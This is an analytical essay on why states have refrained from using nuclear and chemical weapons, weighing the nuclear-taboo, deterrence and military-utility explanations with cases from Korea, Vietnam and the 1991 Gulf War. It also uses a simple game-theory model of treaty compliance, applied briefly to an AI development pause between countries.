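Since 1945 the United States has fought several enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and it did not use its own against them, although no treaty prohibited it from doing so. A policy paper of September 1948, summarised in a State Department (1952) staff study, advised against any commitment that would deny the country the right to use atomic weapons while there was no accepted system of international control. In 1996 the World Court found that using nuclear weapons was generally unlawful, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Price and Tannenwald nevertheless think the unwritten nuclear norm is probably stronger than the written one against gas.

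In 1945 there was no norm against using nuclear weapons. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. American bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities, and the burden of proof fell on the few officials and scientists who had doubts about using the bomb.

Five years later, in late 1950, attitudes to the bomb had changed. Chinese armies were driving American troops back down the Korean peninsula, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb only the year before, could do little harm to the United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff identified mostly practical reasons against using atomic weapons: they had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, they saw few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide the battle would lose its deterrent value. But a State Department official also warned that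 the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would do political harm even if it destroyed no more than ordinary bombs. When Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to argue against them.

Tannenwald doubts that the practical reasons were independent of the norm. Whether officers found targets for atomic weapons in Korea tended to depend on whether they favoured using them. In March 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University reported that there were many large targets, but that almost no troops had trained for atomic warfare. Tannenwald traces the lack of training partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. She and Price make a similar argument about the lack of preparation for gas warfare in 1940. The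 argument is plausible but hard to refute, since one can trace almost any practical obstacle to an earlier scruple.

### "Somehow or other the tabu"

Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had no such reluctance. The best evidence for the norm comes from his administration, which wanted to get rid of it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records that on 11 February he suggested the United States consider using tactical atomic weapons around Kaesong, where the Chinese and North Koreans had packed troops into a small sanctuary left over from the armistice talks. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke of a "moral problem" and said the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, a "false distinction" he wanted to break down. Eisenhower added that if the allies objected,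 the United States might ask them for three or more extra divisions instead.

On 31 March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that "somehow or other the tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time. State Department minutes show that at another meeting that spring, Eisenhower argued that atomic weapons might be cheaper than conventional ones against Chinese dugouts.

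The 1953 minutes are better evidence of a nuclear taboo than leaders' memoirs. Eisenhower and Dulles were complaining about the taboo in secret to their own advisers, and they had no motive to invent an obstacle they wanted to remove. Sceptics can fairly discount memoirs, because leaders like to describe their restraint as principle and talk of a taboo may be self-justification. Truman recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people, and he may have believed it, but he was also writing his own history.

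We cannot tell from the minutes whether the obstacle would have stopped them. In May the Council approved a plan for a major attack on China, using atomic weapons, if the talks failed. As General Collins outlined it, American troops would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then hit them with atomic weapons. The plan would have broken both taboos. China accepted terms a few weeks later, and Tannenwald concedes that luck was part of the reason the United States did not use the bomb in Korea. She claims only that the taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and so gained time.

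"World opinion" included fear as well as moral objections. Eisenhower told the March meeting that the allies feared becoming the battleground in an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. To that extent, the Soviet bomb deterred the United States indirectly, by frightening allies such as Britain and France. After the truce, Churchill, who had wanted to drench German cities with gas nine years earlier, opposed using atomic weapons even if the communists resumed the war, unless the allies agreed in advance. He predicted a world-wide revulsion, according to State Department minutes.

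### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

American officials considered using atomic weapons again in the spring of 1954, when Vietnamese forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. An American army study concluded that atomic weapons could relieve the garrison. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Army Planning Division Completes A Study*, critics objected to the study's military reasoning and the likely political consequences, and the army's chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, had it shelved. Mediapart's *Dien Bien Phu* (2014) reports that a senior French diplomat remembered Dulles asking the French foreign minister whether he would like two atomic bombs. Schelling cites a suggestion by McGeorge Bundy, a later national security adviser, that Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs hoped both to help the garrison and to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable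 by using them. If so, they probably thought a norm against using them already existed.

Dulles had another opportunity in the Taiwan Strait, where Communist China threatened Quemoy and Matsu, small islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. According to Alexander's *Atomic War Over Quemoy?*, he told Eisenhower in March 1955 that defending them would require atomic weapons, and Eisenhower agreed. That month Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use such weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thinks Eisenhower might have authorised them against an invasion fleet with no civilians nearby, but China did not invade.

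During the second Taiwan Strait crisis, in 1958, Eisenhower overruled commanders who wanted to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the strait, according to declassified Air Force documents described in The New York Sun's *Report Eisenhower Opposed Using Nuclear Weapons*. State Department officials, worried by Dulles's enthusiasm for using the weapons, estimated how many civilians a tactical nuclear strike would kill on the islands. Price and Tannenwald say there is some reason to believe the estimates made him less enthusiastic.

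### Vietnam and Iraq

The United States lost in Vietnam without using any of its nuclear weapons. Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in this restraint. Small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, and he thought they might well have killed fewer people than the war did.

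Some of the restraint was strategic. Officials worried that nuclear strikes would bring China into the war, though the Joint Chiefs thought this less likely than the civilians did. But strategy does not explain all of it. George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson in 1965 that the United States would be accused of using nuclear weapons "against non-whites only". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in a discussion of military options in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which the government would consider using nuclear weapons. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged the marines at Khe Sanh, the American commander set up a secret group to study nuclear options, but officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak.

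The aversion extended even to weapons that would use a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional munitions at the enemy. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the military, briefed State Department planners on hypothetical devices of this kind. In one example the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners found the ideas technically intriguing but unanimously rejected them.

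Nixon had fewer qualms about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis. Tannenwald finds this denial overstated. She sees little reason to think Nixon would have refrained if he could have used the weapons in secret, which implies that the taboo restrained him because other people held it.

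By the 1991 Gulf War, senior US officials were themselves defending the norm against using nuclear weapons. When General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was asked about nuclear options, he said not to even think about them. The White House chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that". President Bush had privately decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used gas. Schelling had thought a devastating gas attack would create a strong temptation to reply with battlefield nuclear weapons.

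This is still the weakest of the tests, because the coalition could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had built up such good alternatives partly because it regarded nuclear weapons as a last resort. She also notes that a norm focused on one kind of weapon can make others look acceptable. While officials congratulated themselves on avoiding nuclear weapons, the coalition wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and large numbers of civilians died of disease and deprivation.

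### Taboo, tradition or bright line

Tannenwald defines a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition that carries a sense of danger and covers things people do not do or even discuss. She admits that the norm of the early 1950s was not yet a taboo in this full sense, but she uses the word partly because the leaders themselves used it.

The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word, since nuclear states still plan for nuclear war and threaten it. He describes a tradition of non-use instead. He argues that leaders hold back largely because being the first to break it would damage their country's reputation and set a precedent for others, and that they might give it up if the stakes were high enough. This account fits Nixon much better than McNamara. It fits the Korean War badly, because there was hardly any tradition to protect at the time. Schelling did not recall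 anyone in 1950 giving much weight to preserving one.

Schelling argued that everyone can see the difference between using no nuclear weapons and using one, while there is no natural stopping place between a small nuclear weapon and a large one. This was true even though by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so that Eisenhower's comparison with bullets was not absurd. Similar lines held in Korea without negotiation. American aircraft did not bomb air bases in China, and Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets so that their raids counted as coming from Korea. Cohen's devices failed because they crossed the line between none and one, even though they would have done no nuclear damage on the battlefield.

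A bright line also lets rivals restrain themselves without admitting it. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet the Soviet Union spent heavily on aircraft to carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war that was bound to go nuclear. Schelling regards this spending, and NATO's, as a form of arms control no less real than a treaty. Neither side needed inspectors to confirm what the other was building, because an air force is hard to hide.

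The three ideas overlap. Schelling himself calls the nuclear norm a curse, and Tannenwald's instrumental norm is close to Paul's tradition. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a recent article in *International Organization*, argues that researchers have forced the reasons for non-use into "rationalist" and "normative" categories and so overlooked the different routes to it. The ideas would differ in their implications for a leader who could use a nuclear weapon once and never be found out. Reputation and precedent would give that leader no reason to refrain, but a taboo that the leader personally shared still would.

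### What would count against the view

It would be circular to infer a taboo from decades of non-use and then explain the non-use by the taboo. Tannenwald tries to avoid this by looking for evidence of the belief in what officials said while they were deciding, separately from what they did. She includes 1945, when the United States did use the bomb, and chooses later cases in which fear of nuclear retaliation was not officials' main concern. If only material interests had mattered, she argues, officials would have discussed targets, stockpiles and escalation without mentioning a taboo or saying that nuclear use was wrong.

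Tannenwald's theory is hard to test because she also expects the strongest norms to go unspoken. Dulles's complaints in 1953 support it, but so would complete silence in 1991. Her burden-of-proof test helps, because one can check how people who propose using the weapon are treated. In 1945 those who doubted the bomb's use had to explain themselves, and by 1991 the few public advocates of nuclear use were being dismissed as cranks. Another gap, which Price and Tannenwald acknowledge, is that they did not study weapons that never attracted a taboo.

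The case for these taboos would be weaker if wartime records showed officials rejecting a weapon on cost alone when it would clearly have helped and the enemy could not retaliate. It would also be weaker if allies and voters accepted a nuclear attack as ordinary warfare. The American plan of May 1953 and Churchill's squadrons of 1940 already count against a taboo in the strict sense, though not against the weaker claim that a norm made first use less attractive. Surveys such as *Atomic Aversion*, which found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among the American public, also pose a problem for a theory that relies so heavily on public opinion.

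Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the United States, and Tannenwald grants that an open democracy may be an easy case. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat in Afghanistan in the 1980s without using nuclear weapons. Schelling never heard any public discussion of the possibility and concluded that the Soviets had absorbed the inhibition against using them. But Soviet leaders did not settle such questions in public. If minutes showed that they had considered using nuclear weapons and decided against it only for lack of targets, that would seriously weaken his conclusion and Tannenwald's.

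## The case that fear of retaliation restrains states

On the deterrence view, a government refrains from using a banned weapon because the victim would notice an attack and could retaliate. This restraint doesn't require inspectors or depend on whether leaders think using gas is immoral.

Julian Lewis, a British member of Parliament who has written a study of British military planning in the 1940s, argued in a letter to The Times, *Churchill and Gas* (Lewis, 2013), that the Geneva Protocol had "virtually no effect" on either side's decision not to start gas warfare. He attributed that decision entirely to mutual deterrence, and argued that Germany gassed the Jews because they could not hit back. Historians often cite John Ellis van Courtland Moon for the deterrence account of 1939–45, chiefly his *Chemical weapons and deterrence* (1984). EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review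 of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on the Allies and chemical warfare, similarly concludes from her account that governments may have cited the law, but other motives held them back.

### Who used gas, and on whom

The best evidence for this view is where states have used gas and where they have not. Italy and Japan gassed enemies who could barely retaliate, while Britain and Germany did not gas each other in the Second World War. The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War* (2017) describes the same pattern after 1945. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s against royalist forces who had none. In the October 1973 war, neither the Arab states nor Israel used it, even when Israeli troops could threaten Cairo and Damascus.

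American plans between the wars also support this case. American cities, unlike European ones, were beyond the reach of enemy bombers. Citing a later study by Moon, Trefz reports in *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV* that as late as 1938 the joint army and navy plan for a war with Japan authorised toxic gas from the first day. Roosevelt later ruled out first use, so the plan is evidence of how officers thought when they had little to fear, not of what the country did.

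Hermann Goering, the head of the German air force, explained Germany's restraint at the Nuremberg trials by saying that its army relied so heavily on horses that Allied gas would have crippled its supply lines. He was a defendant, like Speer and Ambros, but it is hard to see what he gained from such an unheroic explanation.

Lewis relies mainly on the British papers of July 1944, which support his case less than he thinks. Churchill's remark that only fear of retaliation had kept Germany from using gas was a guess about German motives. Lewis also stresses that the chiefs of staff left moral considerations out of their report, but Churchill had asked them for a cold-blooded calculation. They mainly objected that gas might not be useful, and they treated German retaliation mostly as a risk to public morale.

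### Iraq in 1991

The most common post-war example is the Gulf War. Iraq had gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, yet it did not use gas against the American-led coalition, even though it was losing badly. Press reports during the fighting, citing intercepted messages, said Iraqi commanders had permission to use gas once the ground attack began. But according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), coalition troops found no chemical rounds in the stocks they captured around Kuwait.

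*Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan 2000) gives the fullest account of the threats that preceded this. On 9 January 1991 President Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for unconscionable acts. The secretary of state, James Baker, told the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States would remove Iraq's government if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was also possible. This was a bluff, since Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation the previous December. Other officials improvised threats, including Lieutenant General Walter Boomer, the marine commander, who promised reporters "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up.

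Iraqi officials later said the threats had worked. General Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer gas with nuclear weapons. In 1995 officials told United Nations inspectors much the same about Iraq's biological warheads. Aziz told an American interviewer in 1996 that it was "not wise" to use such weapons against such an enemy. Baker says that Saddam, questioned after his capture, remembered the substance of the Geneva warning. Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War* quotes both Aziz and Baker.

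Sagan gives three reasons for doubting this testimony. Saddam could win sympathy abroad, especially in the Arab world, by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. He also had to explain his restraint to his own officers, and saying he had saved Iraqis from a nuclear holocaust sounded better than admitting he had feared for his own position. The most serious reason is that Bush's letter forbade terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields as well as the use of chemical or biological weapons, yet Iraq ordered terrorist attacks and set the oil fields on fire. A defender of deterrence can reply that Baker had tied his threat to remove the regime specifically to chemical and biological weapons, so Saddam had reason to think using them was more dangerous. Still, Sagan is right that Iraq's restraint doesn't by itself show that the nuclear threat worked.

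Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 complicate the story further. The historian David Palkki summarised them at a 2010 meeting, which The Washington Institute reported in *Captured Documents*. Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not Iraq used gas, and his government rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad. He also believed that Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. Threatening a punishment adds little if the target already expects it whatever he does. The third common explanation, that Iraq was technically unable to use the weapons, is no stronger. In January 1991 the head of the weapons programme told Saddam that they were all ready, and Iraq was successfully firing ordinary missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Palkki concluded that deterrence did succeed, but through a mixture of causes that these three explanations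 do not fully cover.

Troops may avoid using gas on a battlefield because it is awkward to use, but the side firing a chemical warhead at a distant city does not face that problem. FAS therefore attributes Iraq's restraint in not firing chemical warheads to fear of retaliation. But Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, examined the captured records on this point and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role in protecting Israel from these weapons.

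Saddam may instead have been keeping his chemical and biological weapons as a last resort for an attack on his regime that never came. A month before he invaded Kuwait, he told his advisers that the Americans, the British and Israel would use atomic weapons against him "if the going gets hard", and that he would then have to use these weapons, according to The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* (2017). Holding them back for this purpose would still be restraint based on calculation, but Saddam and the coalition would each have been trying to deter the other. The case is fair evidence that Iraq weighed the likely consequences, but poor evidence that Baker's hint was the deciding factor.

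### When a promise enforces itself

Countries at war have no higher authority to appeal to, so any rule between them must be one that each side wants to keep as long as the other does. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, calls such rules self-enforcing. According to *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), the rules of war traditionally applied only between parties with matching commitments, and a party could suspend them when the other side broke them. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol set the same two conditions.

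Game theory can make the idea precise. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to keep an agreement or break it. Each gets R (the reward) if both keep it and P (the punishment) if both break it. If only one breaks it, that player gets T (the temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S, because each player then does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

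If the game is played only once, neither player has a reason to comply. If it is repeated, a violation now can lower the violator's later payoffs. The discount factor, d, measures how much later payoffs count. With d = 0.9, a payoff one period away is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. Suppose each player complies until the other breaks the agreement, then never complies again. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, calls this strategy a grim trigger. Suppose also that the victim detects a violation with probability q in the period when it happens, and otherwise never finds out.

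A state that considers a single violation can compare what it gains with what it risks:

1. It gets T this period instead of R, so it gains T − R.
2. If the other side catches it, it gets P instead of R in every later period. The loss is worth d(R − P) for the next period, d²(R − P) for the one after, and so on. These add up to d(R − P)/(1 − d).
3. It suffers that loss only with probability q, so the expected loss is q × d(R − P)/(1 − d).

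Complying pays as long as the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Solving for q gives the condition:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

A state that plans to go on cheating until somebody catches it faces the same condition, because it faces the same choice every period.

Suppose a state receives T = 5 if it cheats while the other complies, R = 3 if both comply and P = 1 if both cheat, and it values each period's payoff at d = 0.9 times the previous period's. Cheating gains it 2, but losing the agreement forfeits future payoffs worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1, which is 18. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating is therefore 2/18, or about 0.11. The agreement survives even if eight violations in nine go unnoticed, because the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating.

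If the prize rises to T = 21 and nothing else changes, cheating gains 18, which is exactly what the agreement is worth, so the agreement holds only if detection is certain (q = 1). For any larger prize, the agreement fails even with certain detection, because the violator would still come out ahead after being punished.

Gas warfare in the Second World War easily met the conditions for retaliation to deter. An army would almost certainly notice a large gas attack, gas offered a local advantage rather than victory, and the war would last long enough for the other side to retaliate. By contrast, the chance of detecting a secret laboratory may be close to zero. The threat of retaliation can therefore replace inspection much more easily for a ban on use than for a ban on possession or development.

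Patience matters as much as detection. With the original payoffs but d = 0.5, q again has to be 1. A government that expects to fall within weeks has a very low d, so by this reasoning Hitler should have been almost impossible to deter in the spring of 1945. Perhaps the officers who would have had to carry out the order could still be deterred, because they expected to outlive him. The Bush administration seems to have reasoned this way in 1990, when it planned to hold Iraqi divisional commanders personally responsible for any use of gas.

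### False alarms and decisive violations

The calculation above assumes that only a real violation triggers punishment, but governments act on rumours, intercepted messages and casualties with unexplained wounds. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem, like drug testing in sport, in which the players must decide how much suspicious evidence justifies punishment.

Even a low rate of false alarms makes an agreement much harder to sustain. Suppose that in every period there is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that ends the agreement for good. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the chance of catching a real violation must now be about 0.21 instead of 0.11 to deter cheating, because complying is less valuable when a state may be punished anyway. Even if no state ever cheats, a false alarm will end the agreement after twenty periods on average.

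States can choose less drastic punishments, which let an agreement recover from a mistake but also deter less. Morrow describes how armies face this dilemma. A large response may look to the enemy like a fresh violation and start a spiral that neither side wanted, while ignoring violations may invite more of them. The dilemma is worse when a government cannot tell whether a violation reflects enemy policy or indiscipline. Early in 1942 Japan promised to apply the rules on prisoners of war, and the Allies, who could not see into Japanese camps, had to judge the promise by what happened on the battlefield. Gas causes less of this trouble because a soldier can seldom start a gas attack on his own initiative, as he can shoot a prisoner. The belligerents also investigated the burned engineers at Jaslo and the discoloured bodies at Kassel before deciding what to do.

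The calculation also assumes that the victim can still retaliate after the violation. A state whose first strike wins the war, or destroys the other side's means of reply, avoids the later losses altogether. Raising T captures part of this, but it is clearer to treat the repeated game as over.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this danger for a pause in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Two countries agree to stop advancing, but either may attempt a breakout by continuing in secret. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. If it finds out too late, the breakout succeeds. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from the pause, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from the race. A successful breakout therefore gains 0.7 over the pause, while timely discovery leaves the country with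 1.0 instead of 3.2, a difference of 2.2. The probability of timely detection needed to deter a breakout is 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

At this seemingly undemanding threshold, a country that breaks out anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Such deterrence discourages cheating by a government that calculates as the model assumes, but it offers little protection against one that miscalculates or places a higher value on a successful breakout. A country that wants breakouts to fail, not just to be unattractive, needs far better detection.

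The time available for a response also shrinks. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 if it began after two, even though the visible gap between the countries stays the same. With Gan's figures, the monitoring needed for deterrence is worth its cost until about month 19. If that cost doubled, neither country would agree to the pause. Two countries of equal ability would have even less time to respond, because any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and deterrence would work only if a small lead were not decisive. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the months are not forecasts. The shrinking response time depends less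 on those payoffs, and it is a problem for unverified prohibitions because their parties would have to rely on whatever their intelligence services found.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares types of AI agreement by how much each increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. The increase is smaller when the other side can resume the race quickly. A treaty can therefore become more stable by reducing the gain from cheating as well as by improving detection.

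### Clear lines and mistaken beliefs

Reciprocity works best when both sides would recognise a violation. Schelling (1980) ran informal experiments in which people had to coordinate without speaking. In one, two players acted as opposing commanders and each drew a line on a map, knowing they would clash unless the lines matched. Twenty-eight people drew their line along the river on the map, while the other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. Schelling concluded that enemies who cannot negotiate need limits that differ from the alternatives in kind and not in degree, even if the result favours one of them.

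A clear line makes real violations easier to detect and false alarms less likely. It also leaves less room for excuses. Germany offered a legal excuse for using gas cylinders at Ypres. Britain and France then used cylinders of their own, and Morrow notes that France was firing gas shells by February 1916. Once the original line was gone, the armies had no obvious place to stop. Schelling thought that fear of this happening can itself preserve a rule, since nobody can be sure of finding a new one in time.

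Expected retaliation restrains a government whether or not the other side is able or willing to carry it out. Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had nerve agents. They did not, but if Hitler believed the claim, it would have deterred him as much as if it had been true. Saddam likewise feared that the United States would use nuclear weapons, though Bush did not intend to.

Restraint that rests on a mistake can end when someone corrects the mistake. Bush, Baker and others revealed in their memoirs that they had been bluffing, and Sagan worries that later presidents will therefore make more explicit threats and then feel obliged to carry them out. Mistakes can also weaken deterrence, because a misinformed leader may underestimate a real threat. Saddam's advisers had learned not to bring him bad news, and on the eve of the war he was confident that his army could fight the United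 States to a standstill.

### Why gas had a line of its own

Price and Tannenwald ask why, if fear of retaliation explains restraint, it stopped the use of gas but not the bombing of cities. The repeated game alone does not explain the difference. When T > R > P > S, complying can be stable, but so can a war in which both sides use gas from the start, because neither gains by stopping alone. Likewise, Gan finds that in the AI model a race remains a possible outcome even when a pause would be stable. Fear of retaliation can keep two enemies observing a limit, but something else has to establish that limit.

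Morrow argues that treaties create a shared expectation of how the other side will behave. Morrow's earlier statistical study, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), found that reciprocity was stronger when both warring parties had ratified the relevant treaty. Schelling, in the extracts on Isegoria, compares an existing convention to a standard-form contract, because countries at war have no time to negotiate the wording and must use the available text or do without. Even a country that never signed may find it convenient to behave as though it had.

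This is a good reply, but accepting it means giving up the purest form of the deterrence view. If the Protocol helped to mark the line that retaliation then enforced, Lewis cannot be right that it had virtually no effect. Price and Tannenwald could accept most of this account, but they would add that people had come to regard gas as shameful, whereas the river on Schelling's map needed no moral meaning to work. If shame mattered too, we would expect some governments to have held back even against an enemy that could not retaliate, a case in which a merely convenient stopping place would have given them no reason to hold back.

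## The case that states give up only weapons they have little use for

Writers who credit norms and writers who credit deterrence agree that governments gave up something valuable by not using their gas in the Second World War. A third group doubts this. If gas was seldom worth using, norms and deterrence had little to prevent, and the Geneva Protocol banned a weapon that the great powers could easily do without.

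Some of these writers point to the physical drawbacks of gas. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro points instead to what armed services believed about how to fight, which can differ between countries that have the same weapon.

### Gas against a mobile army

*Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a 2020 post by the military historian Bret Devereaux on his blog ACOUP, argues that the strongest armies stopped using gas because it doesn't suit the way they fight. Since the First World War they have relied on concealment and rapid movement, with junior officers free to make decisions on the spot. Mustard gas lingers, so an army that breaks an enemy line with it must then cross or avoid the ground it has poisoned. Nerve agents such as sarin disperse faster, but they are expensive and most do not keep long in storage.

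Protection against gas is also cheap. Devereaux, following the biologist Matthew Meselson, compares gas with an equal weight of high explosive. A modern mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, together less than the price of a soldier's rifle, while nothing a soldier can wear will protect against a one-ton bomb. Gas is also less deadly than people imagine. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the Tokyo subway, an enclosed space full of unprotected people, and killed 12. An army would need tons of it against trained troops in the open.

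On this view, gas is mainly useful to weak armies fighting other weak armies. Iraq used gas against Iran after its attempts at mobile warfare failed, and some of the Iranian units it faced lacked enough rifles. The Syrian government used gas in long sieges where its alternative was often to drop barrels packed with explosives and scrap metal. A strong army can beat such opponents without gas. Devereaux puts the deaths in the 1991 Gulf War at 292 for the coalition and more than 25,000 for Iraq.

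Devereaux sees the same calculation in the treaties that great powers accept. The United States and Russia expect to need landmines and cluster munitions and have stayed out of the conventions against them, but they began destroying their chemical weapons. He concludes that great powers allow a ban only once the weapon is no longer useful to them, and that states would use gas again if somebody invented an agent that defeated protective equipment.

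This argument fits the wars since 1945 well, but so does deterrence, because an enemy without masks usually has no gas to retaliate with either. It fits earlier wars less well. Italy had aircraft and far more firepower than Ethiopia, but its commanders still found mustard spray a convenient way to protect their columns. Contaminated ground is also much less of a problem for a defender who wants to keep the enemy out, as General Dill saw when he proposed spraying the British beaches in 1940. Masks and suits also slow soldiers down and tire them, so gas can be worth using even if it kills few.

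Devereaux also argues that, with the German army outside Moscow, neither morality nor fear of escalation would have stopped Stalin from using a weapon that could win the war. Devereaux is probably right about morality, but Germany had gas too, and even a ruthless leader can fear retaliation.

### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

If states give up only weapons they have little use for, a government would use chemicals that are banned or of doubtful legality when it thinks they will help. The United States did so in Vietnam. From 1961 to 1971, its aircraft sprayed almost 77 million litres of herbicide over about 2.6 million hectares to remove the enemy's cover and destroy crops. By mid-1969, its forces had also used some 6,200 tonnes of CS, a tear gas.

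Martin (2016), in *Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons*, traces these decisions through government documents. President Kennedy approved a limited trial of defoliants in November 1961 and a trial of crop destruction in October 1962, after his advisers had argued over both. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, expected an intense communist propaganda campaign about "germ warfare" but judged that killing plants would help enough to justify the risk. Edward Murrow, the head of the US Information Agency, objected that Americans did not use food as a weapon of war, but he opened his memo by conceding that the United States had to use defoliants if they would decide the war. Martin found no policymaker who argued that using any chemical weapon was simply incompatible with the kind of country the United States was.

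Officials recognised a norm against chemical warfare, but they treated it as a political liability they could reduce. One State Department official advised colleagues to say "weed killers" and to avoid any connection with the army's Chemical Corps. The American command in the Pacific suggested that South Vietnam use CS tear gas on rioters first, so that its government could later say it was only doing to its enemies what it did to its own people.

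American use of tear gas in Vietnam nevertheless caused a scandal when the press reported it in March 1965, and the army stopped using it for some months. That September, a marine officer used it without authorisation in a place where civilians were mixed with enemy fighters. Newspapers praised this as humane, and by December commanders could use the tear gases CS and CN as they saw fit. American troops were soon using tear gas to make their conventional weapons deadlier. Ellison's *Chemical Warfare during the Vietnam War* (2011) also describes this change.

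Martin concludes that norms influenced how Washington made these decisions, but military usefulness determined the outcome. Bonds's *Hegemony and Humanitarian Norms* puts more weight on the effort officials had to make to justify their actions. The two readings are compatible, since a government has little reason to rename a weapon unless someone objects to it. But the norm was weak here by Tannenwald's own measure, the burden of proof. Trials never settled whether defoliation or crop destruction helped the war effort, and some officials thought that clearing roadsides also gave ambushers a better view. The spraying continued because troops in the field kept asking for it, and those who wanted to stop it had to prove their case.

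The norm had more force once officials lost their main excuse, which had always been that the herbicides did not harm people. In 1969 a study reported that an ingredient of Agent Orange, one of the main herbicides, caused stillbirths and deformities in mice. In April 1970 the Defense Department suspended the use of Agent Orange over the military's protests. But by then the United States was already reducing its part in the war, and its troops kept using tear gas until they left.

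Vietnam is much weaker evidence about lethal gas. The United States had nearly 40,000 tons of chemical agents by 1968 and did not use the lethal ones. Martin attributes this to their lack of military value in that war, but examines only the decisions on herbicides and tear gas and leaves lethal weapons for later research. Officials also defended tear gas by insisting that it was nothing like the banned gases, which suggests that they expected much worse consequences from using lethal gas.

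### When an armed service has no place for a weapon

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, starts from a comparison that casts doubt on the usual assumption that usefulness is a property of the weapon. Between the wars, governments had singled out three ways of fighting as inhumane: gas, the bombing of non-military targets, and submarine attacks on merchant ships. In 1939 they thought all three were militarily important and wanted the limits on all three to hold. The limits on submarines soon collapsed and those on bombing followed, but Britain and Germany never used gas against each other.

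Legro's explanation is organisational culture, an armed service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. He expects services to differ in how readily they escalate, whereas the usual theory of military organisations is that all of them want freedom of action and will press for escalation once a war has begun. He expects a service that has built its plans around a weapon to treat an accident as a deliberate enemy attack and recommend a response, while one that dislikes the weapon will accept that it was an accident and may even suppress evidence to the contrary.

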